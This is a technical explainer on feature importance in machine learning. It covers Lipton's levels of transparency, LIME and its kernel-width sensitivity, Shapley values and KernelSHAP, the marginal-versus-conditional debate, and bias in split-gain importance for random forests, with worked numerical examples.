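# Explainability and Transparency in Complex Models: What Feature Importance Can and Cannot Reveal

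## What it means to explain a model and to understand it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. These models mostly make predictions, such as the risk that a borrower will default or the probability that a scan shows a tumour. One of the most common kinds of explanation is a list that scores each input to the model by how much it mattered. People can read such a list easily without understanding the model. How much the list helps them understand it depends on the kind of model and on what the scores measure.

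### Functions with adjustable numbers

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given a set of parameters. The input consists of features, such as a person's income, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. The parameters, or weights, are numbers inside the function. During training, an algorithm works through many examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs come close to those answers. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is also a model, with two masses and a distance as its features and the gravitational constant as its only parameter. Gambhir and colleagues hold that machine-learned models differ from such laws only in size, though size is mainly what makes a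 model's calculations hard to follow.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

A decision tree predicts by following a series of yes-or-no questions about the features to a branch that gives the prediction. People quickly become comfortable with trees. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalls showing a group of Colorado judges a large tree built from data on delays in criminal trials. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman did not mention this split, but on the way out heard one judge tell another that the people in District N had been "dragging their feet".

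A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest grows perhaps 50 or 100 trees on the same data, building each partly at random, and takes their majority vote or average. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The gain in accuracy can be large. On one data set of letters, Breiman found that a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest 3.4%. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, because nobody can follow how a hundred trees arrived at a vote.

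A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it (replacing negative values with zero, for instance) and passes the result to the next layer. Each step is no harder than school arithmetic. But in 2019, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, already described networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and the largest networks have become much larger since.

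### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

The word "interpretability" has at least two meanings, which Lipton (2016) distinguishes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to give users further information from a trained model.

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent:

- **Simulatability.** A person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation up to the prediction.
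- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. A node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure. For a linear model they can prove that training will arrive at one unique solution; for deep neural networks, Lipton wrote, they have no comparable guarantee.

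A model can have one of these properties and lack another. In a very large decision tree, the path behind a single prediction may be short enough to check by hand, while the whole tree is too big to take in. A linear model with thousands of features is just as hard to grasp, and if an engineer has built those features by elaborate processing, its weights no longer correspond to anything a person would recognise. Lipton adds that linear models often need this kind of processing to perform as well as neural networks that work on raw data. So linear models and trees are not inherently transparent. The usual claim that they are holds for small models with plain features, but a big one may well be less transparent than a compact neural network.

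Post-hoc explanations can be verbal justifications, pictures of what activates part of a network, sets of similar past cases, or scores for each feature. Lipton compares them with the way people explain their own decisions. A human brain isn't transparent at any of the three levels, yet people still explain their decisions, possibly through a separate process from the one that produced them. Post-hoc methods work on models of any complexity without reducing their accuracy, but a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce explanations that are plausible and false. Lipton gives the human example of a college that attributes its admissions decisions to "leadership" to hide discrimination. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people should use directly readable models wherever the stakes are high.

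The literature uses "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors still separate interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably, and the practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) had no settled distinction either. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticize this "interchangeable misuse". They treat interpretability as something a model has by design, while explainability includes any technique that can clarify a model that lacks it, so a model can be explainable without being interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues generally rule out such models, because they define explainability as the ability to connect an already interpreted model to knowledge of its subject. The meaning of "transparency" also varies. *Explainable Artificial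 Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats it as a property of whole systems and their governance, and credits this partly to Lipton, although Lipton's three levels all concern the model and its training.

From here on, transparency means how well a person can follow how the model itself computes its output. A post-hoc explanation is information about a trained model's outputs that a separate method produces afterwards. Feature importance is a score for how much a feature matters to a model over a whole data set, while an attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one prediction.

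### Why a weight is not an importance

A linear model would seem to make all this unnecessary, since it has one weight per feature and the weights are there to read. Suppose that a model computes

score = 2a − 3b

and that both features have a mean of 1. Leaving the sign aside, b has the larger weight. Now take a person with a = 4 and b = 1. This person's score is 5, and the average score is −1. The whole gap of 6 comes from a, which contributes 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, while b contributes −3 × (1 − 1) = 0. The person is average in b, so b does nothing to set this score apart from anyone else's. For someone with a = 1 and b = 3 the contributions are 0 and −6, and the model is the same.

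This rule multiplies a feature's weight by its distance from the mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give it as the linear case of one version of Shapley values, a widely used attribution method. Using the mean for comparison is also a choice. If we instead compare the first person with someone who has a = 4 and b = 0, and whose score is 8, the shortfall of 3 is entirely due to b. The reference input a method uses for comparison is called its baseline, and an attribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

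*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) uses the words differently. It follows decision theory in reserving "importance" for the weight and calls the 6 and the 0 "influence". In its example of a student's average grade, a course's importance is its number of credits, while its influence is defined only relative to a reference level, such as the average grades of other students. This works for grades because every course uses the same scale, but features rarely do. Switching a model's income feature from dollars to thousands of dollars makes its weight a thousand times larger without changing any prediction.

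In *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, the scikit-learn documentation fits a linear model of the logarithm of hourly wages to an American survey from 1985. The weight for not belonging to a union is −0.117, more than three times the size of the weight for a year of work experience, 0.035. These weights can't be compared directly, because union membership is a yes-or-no feature and experience in the survey runs from 0 to 55 years. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, makes them comparable across this group of people. The result is about 0.43 for experience and about 0.045 for union membership. In a group whose members all had about the same experience, experience would have hardly any importance by this measure, even though the model was the same.

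A feature's weight also depends on which other features the model includes. In the wage data, older people earn more, yet the weight for age is negative because the model also includes experience, so the weight describes how wages differ with age among people with equal experience. (Age and experience rise together so closely that both weights are unstable anyway.) Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination. People who are old, very young or immunodeficient have a higher risk of flu, and they may also be more likely to get the vaccine. If no feature identifies these people, vaccination can act as a sign of frailty, and its weight may be positive, as though the vaccine raised the risk. If the model includes indicators for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency, the weight may become negative, though both weights are calculated correctly.

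### Models with no weight to read

A nonlinear model does not have a single weight for each feature. If score = a × b, raising a by 1 adds 3 to the score of someone with b = 3 and nothing to the score of someone with b = 0. In a forest, the same feature may appear in hundreds of splits with different thresholds, and each split affects only the cases that reach it. In a neural network, a feature has a separate weight for each first-layer unit that receives it, and later layers combine the results with those of the other features.

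A method therefore has to construct a score, which involves decisions. Främling proposes holding a person's other features fixed, moving one feature through its full range, and dividing the resulting swing in the output by the largest swing that all the features together can produce. Let a and b each run from 0 to 5. For the linear model 2a − 3b, the score is 10/25 = 0.4 for a and 15/25 = 0.6 for b, whoever the person is. For a × b, it depends on the person: a scores 0.2 when b is 1 and 0.8 when b is 4. In the linear model, b now ranks above a for everybody, including the person whose entire distance from the average came from a. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The central point of Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions that define it.

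Rudin notes that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the parameters removes only the secrecy. A confidential scoring formula with five terms becomes transparent once it is published, whereas a file of several million numbers lets people run, test and copy a network without being able to say what most of the numbers do. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) likewise observes that access to a network's weights does not necessarily make the model more interpretable. Publication does help researchers, since many explanation methods need access to a model's internals.

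### The model's behaviour, its working, and the world

People who consult an importance score may want to know how the output responds when the feature changes, how the model computes the output, or how the feature matters in the world that the data came from. In the wage model, one more year of education raises the predicted wage by about 13%. The model multiplies the years of education by 0.0547 and adds the product to the logarithm of the wage. One number is enough to answer the first two questions, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse.

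Explaining a model's behaviour and understanding how it works become different things when the model is harder to read. One program could calculate 2a − 3b by the formula, and another could look the answer up in a stored table with an entry for every pair of values. Their outputs always agree, so any method that only varies the inputs and watches the outputs must give both programs the same scores. Those scores cannot show which program is running. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the formal properties that an attribution method may have. It is reasonable to want it in a description of behaviour, but it makes even an accurate description weak evidence about what goes on inside the model.

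The wage model cannot show how much a further year of schooling would raise somebody's pay. The scikit-learn documentation notes that technically able people may stay in school longer, in which case part of the 13% reflects ability and the real effect of schooling is smaller. Breiman made the general point in 2001, when the models at issue were mostly linear regressions. He wrote that conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball, and would do well on new pictures from the same source. A high importance score for colour would then correctly describe how the classifier works but reveal very little about basketballs.

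Ewald and Bothmann (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, argue that importance scores can help people who want to learn about the world, under certain conditions that differ by method. Two cases from Chen and colleagues show that what counts as a good score depends on its purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, so a feature the model never uses should score zero. A biologist looking for the genes behind a response to a cancer drug is not interested in the particular model, since many others would have fitted the data about as well. If two genes vary together and the model uses only one, a zero for the other is correct about the model but could lead the biologist to drop the gene that matters.

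## Dividing one prediction among its features: LIME and Shapley values

Some attribution methods work on any model, whether a random forest, a neural network or a company's secret scoring formula, because they only send it inputs and record its outputs. The best known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses an idea from game theory. Their attributions describe how a model's outputs change with its inputs, but not how the model computes them.

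### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They accepted that no short description will fit a complex model everywhere, and looked for a simple formula that fits it near a single input. Suppose a classifier has decided that a message comes from a discussion group on atheism. LIME then goes through four steps:

1. **Perturb the input.** LIME makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes randomly chosen words from each. With an image, it greys out patches of similar pixels.
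2. **Query the model.** It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "Atheism".
3. **Weight the copies by closeness.** A copy z at distance D from the original x gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), so a copy that has lost two words counts for more than one that has lost fifty. The number σ, called the kernel width, sets how fast the weights fall.
4. **Fit a sparse linear model.** Its features are the presence or absence of each word, and it may use only a few of them, say ten. LIME picks these with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then chooses their weights to minimize the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the classifier and g the linear model.

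The linear model g is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one, and its weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier would probably do badly on messages from anywhere else. A rough explanation was enough to expose this problem because the suspicious words were at the top of the list and anyone could check them against the data.

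LIME can vary a text by deleting words, but it can't delete a person's age, so it needs another way to vary tabular data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses how the standard LIME software handles tables of numbers. The software divides each feature's values into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. It then generates artificial people by randomly drawing a range for each feature and a value within that range. An artificial person gets less weight the more of their features fall outside the ranges of the person whose prediction is being explained. As a result, two people whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions.

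### How large the neighbourhood should be

The kernel width determines which samples count as "near" the input, and changing it can change the explanation. Suppose a model has a single feature, f(x) = x³ − 3x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. A straight line fitted to evenly spread samples between −1 and 1 has a slope of −2.4. If the samples run from −3 to 3, the slope is +2.4. Both lines are valid because the output falls as x passes through 0 but rises overall between −3 and 3.

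The same thing happens with realistic models. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on a standard data set of 1,000 German credit customers with 20 features. They used LIME to explain its predictions twice, halving the kernel width the second time, and a fifth of the coefficients changed sign. For those features, whether a customer was told that the feature helped or hurt would have depended on the kernel width, a setting few customers would know about.

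Making the neighbourhood very small doesn't solve the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that all of tabular LIME's coefficients shrink to zero as the width does, and Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, saw this happen on a data set of wines at a width of 0.1. The default in their experiment was 0.75, for which they found no justification. A very wide kernel gives every invented person about the same weight. The coefficient for age then mostly compares the model's average output for people in this person's age range with its average output for everyone, which is useful but hardly local.

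Widths between these extremes trade closeness of fit against stability. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) fitted LIME to a one-dimensional curve at many widths. Narrow neighbourhoods gave lines that followed the curve closely but varied from run to run, because few samples carried any weight, while wide ones gave stable lines that fitted worse. They propose choosing the quality of fit first, for example an R² of 0.9, and letting the software find the widest kernel that achieves it. This makes the choice explicit, though someone still has to set the target. Garreau and von Luxburg favour large widths and accept the default, while *Green LIME* (2025) describes the question as still under discussion and finds a sensible width hard to specify when the shape of the model's output is unknown.

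Instability between runs is easier to deal with, because the coefficients settle towards fixed values as more samples are drawn. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists this instability among the method's main problems, along with poor locality and poor fit. But the values the coefficients settle towards may still be poor. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with two newer methods that impose a constraint on the surrogate that LIME does not. LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times theirs at every neighbourhood size, and it was higher with 100,000 samples than theirs was with 100.

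### What a surrogate can be faithful to

Rudin argues that explanations of this kind must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agreed with the original model on every input, we could use it instead of the original. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and someone who receives an explanation cannot know which group they are in. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness is often impossible short of a full description of the model, and they promise only a good fit near the input. They also propose measuring that fit on the perturbed samples and showing it to the user.

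But a surrogate can fit well and still use different features from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS scores with race as one of the features, found that race mattered, and accused COMPAS of depending on it. In these data, race is correlated with age and criminal history. COMPAS also seems to be nonlinear, so a linear formula cannot fully reproduce how it uses age and criminal history, and the surrogate may have used race to make up some of the difference. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race except through these correlations. Even if she is right, that would not settle whether the scores are fair.

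This objection applies less directly to LIME. ProPublica had the scores of real people, whose age, criminal record and race vary together. LIME varies each feature separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that its version for tabular data gives no weight, apart from sampling noise, to features that the model ignores. With access to COMPAS, LIME would probably have avoided the mistake, but it would have needed scores for people who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of convictions.

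Rudin suggests that we stop calling such outputs explanations and call them "summary statistics" or "trends", and accepts that they can be useful under those names. Read as a summary, ProPublica's surrogate describes how COMPAS scores differ by race among people of similar age and record, as far as a linear formula can adjust for these, and a journalist has good reason to report that. The error was to conclude from the surrogate's weight for race that COMPAS itself uses race. Renaming the outputs helps a defendant less, because a defendant needs to know about one particular score, which the summary may get wrong.

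### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how people who have earned something together should divide it, when what each person adds depends on who else is taking part. For attribution, the features are the players, and they divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Let v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

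φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty one. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that i makes when it arrives.

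Suppose that a model has two features and that v(none) = 5, v(1) = 10, v(2) = 3 and v(1 and 2) = 12. There are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| 2, then 1 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Average | 7 | 0 |

The prediction is 12 and the baseline is 5, and feature 1 gets the whole difference of 7. Feature 2 gets zero because it lowers the output by 2 on its own and raises it by 2 when feature 1 is present, and these effects average to zero. Splitting the same four numbers into separate and joint effects would show that feature 2 does affect the output.

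The case for dividing the difference in this way rests on a proof. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties, or axioms, that only the Shapley value has together:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to v(all features) − v(none). In attribution this is completeness.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
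- **Dummy player.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero. The reverse does not hold, as feature 2 has just demonstrated.
- **Linearity.** If we add the outputs of two models, each feature's values add up as well, and if we double the output, its value doubles.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this result to a wide audience with SHAP. One of their conditions, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy their conditions among methods that, like LIME, explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. The theorem specifies how to divide the total once v is given, but not how to calculate v(S). It also doesn't establish whether people who want an explanation need this kind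 of division, a question that later formal critiques of SHAP address.

SHAP and LIME also compare a prediction with different averages. In an example from Aas and colleagues, a model predicts the probability that a driver will crash. Shapley values divide the gap between the driver's risk and the average for all licensed drivers, while LIME uses the average for similar drivers. Being 19 may account for much of the gap between a young man and drivers in general, but very little of the gap between him and other young men. If a model switches between two formulas, the wider comparison can give a nonzero Shapley value even to a feature that appears only in the formula not used for this person, as Amoukou and Brunel show.

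### Shapley values by regression

The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so ten features have 1,024 sets and thirty have more than a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at around ten features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids this limit by estimating Shapley values with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

Each row of the regression stands for one set S, with a 1 for every feature present and a 0 for every feature absent. The regression fits φ₀ plus the φs of the present features to v(S), and each row has the weight

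k(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set. This forces the fit to pass exactly through the baseline and the prediction, which guarantees completeness.

With two features, each set containing one feature has a weight of 1/2. In the example above, φ₀ must be 5, and φ₁ and φ₂ must add up to 7. Within those constraints, the regression fits φ₁ and φ₂ as closely as possible to the effect of each feature alone, which is +5 for feature 1 and −2 for feature 2. These effects add up to 3, which is 4 short of 7. Because the weights are equal, the regression adds 2 to each, giving 7 and 0 again.

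LIME's weights would give a different result. If each absent feature cut a row's weight to a third, an ordinary weighted regression on the same four numbers would return 8 and 1, which add up to 9 instead of 7. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice between the two kinds of weight considerably affects how a method divides nonlinear effects among features.

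The regression also shows that Shapley values summarize the model much as a surrogate does. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes them as the coefficients of the additive model that best approximates v under these weights. In the example, that additive model gives 12 when only feature 1 is present, though v(1) is 10, and 5 when only feature 2 is present, though v(2) is 3. Completeness requires it to be exact only for the baseline and the full prediction, which it is.

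In practice, KernelSHAP samples the sets. Small sets and nearly complete ones get the most weight. With ten features, a set of one has seventy times the weight of a set of five. Sampling sets in proportion to their weights can therefore get close to the exact Shapley values fairly quickly. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the regression is certain to return the exact values only when it includes every set.

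### What "absent" means

Most models need a value for every feature, so nobody can simply run one with some features missing. To calculate v(S), a method has to fill the gaps and average the outputs. There are two common ways to do it:

- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The present features keep this person's values, and the absent ones take values from the data at random, whether or not these go with the present ones.
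- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The absent features take only values that occur together with the present ones.

It makes no difference which we use if the features are independent, but the results can differ widely if they aren't. For example, suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model never uses. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 1 for this person.

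| Present features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Under the conditional definition, anyone who knows that x₂ is 1 also knows that x₁ is 1, and so knows the output. The conditional Shapley values are therefore one half each, while the marginal values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Both pairs satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms apply to v and the two definitions give different v.

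The term "SHAP value" is used for both kinds. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation feasible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains that KernelSHAP is therefore meant to estimate conditional values but calculates marginal ones. TreeSHAP, its counterpart for tree ensembles, has a version for each kind.

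### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal values are the right ones to use. They worked through an example much like the one above and objected to giving credit to a feature that the model ignores. Their argument is causal, but it concerns what causes the program's output, and they distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Even if age and income are linked in the world, we can enter a new age without changing the income. The effect of setting some inputs in this way, while the others keep their usual distribution, is exactly the marginal v(S), and we can calculate it without knowing anything about causes in the world. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut was correct and its official definition was mistaken, so researchers who try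 to improve it by estimating conditional values more accurately make it worse.

Aas and colleagues define v(S) as the conditional expectation of the model's output given the features in S, which is the best guess, under squared error, for someone who knows only those features. Real features are rarely independent, and Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can produce badly wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In their simulations, methods that modelled the dependence came closer to the true Shapley values than KernelSHAP did. Because the "true" values in this comparison were conditional ones, the simulations are good evidence about how to estimate conditional values, but they don't test whether those are the right values to use.

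Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose, because marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They tested this idea on the cases of the loan applicant and the biologist. For the loans, they trained a linear classifier on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal values. This result was nearly certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is the amount the score changes when the feature is set to its average. It does confirm that marginal values are the right choice for finding out which inputs would change this model's predictions.

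The result of the gene experiment was harder to predict. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values did. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, also improved the marginal ranking. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours, so a biologist may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

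Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because each option has its own problems. Conditional values require an estimate of how the features depend on each other for every possible set, which takes a lot of modelling unrelated to the model being examined. They also depend on which features we list. In the example with attributions of 7 and 0, if v is conditional and we list an exact copy of feature 2 as a third feature, feature 1 rises to 7⅔, and feature 2 and its copy get −⅓ each, even though every prediction stays the same. If one copy were a legally protected characteristic and the other an innocent-looking stand-in for it, two auditors could report different figures for the same model, depending on whether they listed one or both.

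Marginal values avoid this problem but rely on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a feature x₃ that is always the product of x₁ and x₂. To find the marginal v for x₁ and x₂, we must give the model values of x₃ that don't equal that product. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may not be sensible, yet they affect the attributions for real people. A dishonest developer can also build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses.

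None of this refutes Janzing and colleagues on their own terms, since the model's output for an impossible input is also part of what the model does. But it shows that "true to the model" covers more than the model's behaviour on people who might actually apply. The label "true to the data" also needs qualifying. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) note in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* that conditional values are still calculated from the model's outputs, so they reflect both the model and the data. They may not show a real-world relationship that the model failed to learn.

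Michiels and colleagues would rather report both aspects than choose between them. They imagine the model f = x₁ in a court, where x₁ is a criminal record and x₂ is race, and in a hospital, where x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. The convict wants to know whether the model uses race, and should be told that it doesn't. The patient may want to hear about obesity, even though the model never uses it, because losing weight might lower the heart rate. The method splits each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes through dependence on other features. For the exact copy, the half that goes to x₁ is all direct, and the half that goes to x₂ comes entirely through x₁. Race therefore has a direct part of zero, although the direct part is not the same as the marginal value, which was 1 for x₁. The half that goes to obesity reflects how obesity and a high heart rate tend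 to occur together in the data, but the advice to lose weight depends on obesity being a cause of the high heart rate.

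## How feature importance is computed for tree ensembles

LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. With a tree ensemble, we can also read every split and see how many training cases went each way. Two of the three common importance scores for tree ensembles rely on this information. Split gain adds up how much each feature's splits improved the fit during training, and TreeSHAP uses the layout of the trees to calculate Shapley values quickly. The third score, permutation importance, works on any model, though Breiman introduced it for random forests.

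### Split gain

At each node, the algorithm that grows a tree tries out features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. For classification, the usual measure of how mixed a group is, its Gini impurity, is

H = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group in class k. H is 0 if everyone in the group belongs to the same class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two classes. For regression, H is the variance of the target within the group. A split then reduces impurity by

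Δ = w × H(node) − w_left × H(left) − w_right × H(right)

where each w is the fraction of all training cases that reach that node. A feature's split gain in one tree is the sum of Δ over every split that uses it, and its split gain in a forest is the average over the trees. The score also goes by the names Gini importance and mean decrease in impurity (MDI).

Suppose a tree starts with 100 borrowers, of whom 50 repaid their loans and 50 defaulted. The impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. A split on income divides the borrowers into two groups of 50, with repayment rates of 80% and 20%. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, so the split adds 0.5 − ½ × 0.32 − ½ × 0.32 = 0.18 to income's importance. The same split at a node reached by a tenth of the borrowers would add 0.018.

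Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, prove that a feature's split gain in a single tree, divided by the variance of the target, is an R², the share of the variance in the training data that the feature's splits explain by themselves. If we code repayment as 1 and default as 0, the income split explains 0.18/0.5 = 36% of the variance. Split gain therefore measures fit on the same data that the algorithm used to choose the splits.

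### High scores for useless features

A feature can fit the training data by chance. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, generated 1,000 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical features that had 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally likely categories. The target was random and unrelated to all five features. They grew a forest of 100 trees on these data and repeated this 100 times. All five features got positive importance scores, and among the categorical features the scores rose with the number of categories. The continuous feature usually ranked first in regression, and the feature with 20 categories ranked first in classification.

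They then made the two-category feature the only predictive one. The target was numerical, equal to ρ times this feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the feature ranked first only when ρ exceeded 0.6. In a harder test with ten features, the useful one again had two values, and it shifted the probability of one class only from 45% to 55%. It ranked about fourth on average when the trees were three levels deep and came last when they were ten levels deep.

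Split gain can also rank uninformative features highly on real data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to American census records and trained a forest to predict which people earned more than $50,000 a year. The random column ranked third of 14 features in importance by split gain. Another of the top three was a survey weight, which is the number of people each respondent represents and is unlikely to help much in predicting income.

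*Understanding Random Forests* (2014), a doctoral thesis, proposes two causes of this bias. One is that small samples tend to look purer than the population they come from. If a node has n cases, half in each class, and is split by a rule unrelated to the classes, the two groups will rarely both be exactly half and half, so the impurity falls by an average of 0.5/(n − 1). That is 0.0005 for a node with 1,000 cases and 0.056 for a node with ten. In a training set of 1,000, the node with ten cases has a weight of only 0.01, which reduces its 0.056 to 0.00056. A useless split therefore adds about the same small amount wherever it is in the tree, and these amounts add up because a deep tree can have hundreds of such splits. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li and Wang (2019) prove a bound on the bias that is also larger for deep trees than for shallow ones.

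The other cause is that features with many values have more possible splits. A yes-or-no feature can divide a node in only one way, while a continuous feature with 1,000 different values can divide it in 999. Some software also tries every way of sorting a feature's categories into two groups, which gives 524,287 possible splits for 20 categories. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, and the best of 999 useless splits looks better than the single split of a useless yes-or-no feature. So a continuous feature with no information is chosen at many nodes, especially deep in the tree, where the useful features have little left to explain.

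Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased variable importance for random forests*, points out that random forests resist overfitting in their predictions but not in their importance scores. Some trees predict too high and others too low, so averaging cancels much of the error. But the gain from a split is never negative on the training data, so averaging over more trees cannot bring a useless feature's score down to zero.

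Even without sampling error, split gain depends on how the trees were grown. *Understanding Random Forests* uses the example of a digital display on which seven lights form the digits 0 to 9, with data that match the true distribution exactly. In trees that pick a light at random for each split, light 4 scores slightly higher than light 3, and light 1 higher than light 7. In trees that choose the best of all seven lights, both rankings reverse. The first split now always uses light 2 or light 5, so the other lights are scored only on the information they add after that split. The lights carry the same information about the digits in both cases, and the scores add up to the same total.

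### Corrections to split gain

Conditional inference forests remove the bias by changing how the trees are grown. At each node, they choose a feature by a statistical test of its association with the target, and only then look for the best split, so a feature gains nothing from having many possible splits. According to *Just add noise* (2026), running these tests at every split makes the method too slow even with a moderate number of features. Another approach adds decoys, which have the same form as the real features but carry no information, and uses their scores to estimate how much to subtract from the real features' scores.

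Zhou and Hooker's own correction uses held-out data, which a forest provides for free. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases that leaves out about a third of them, known as its out-of-bag cases. For classification, Zhou and Hooker replace the impurity with

H′ = 1 − Σ pₖ p′ₖ

where pₖ is the share of class k among a node's training cases and p′ₖ its share among the out-of-bag cases. Suppose that the split on income was a fluke, and that the out-of-bag borrowers in both groups are half and half. Then H′ in each group is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as before the split, and the gain is 0. If the out-of-bag borrowers divide 80/20 and 20/80 as well, the gain is 0.18 as before.

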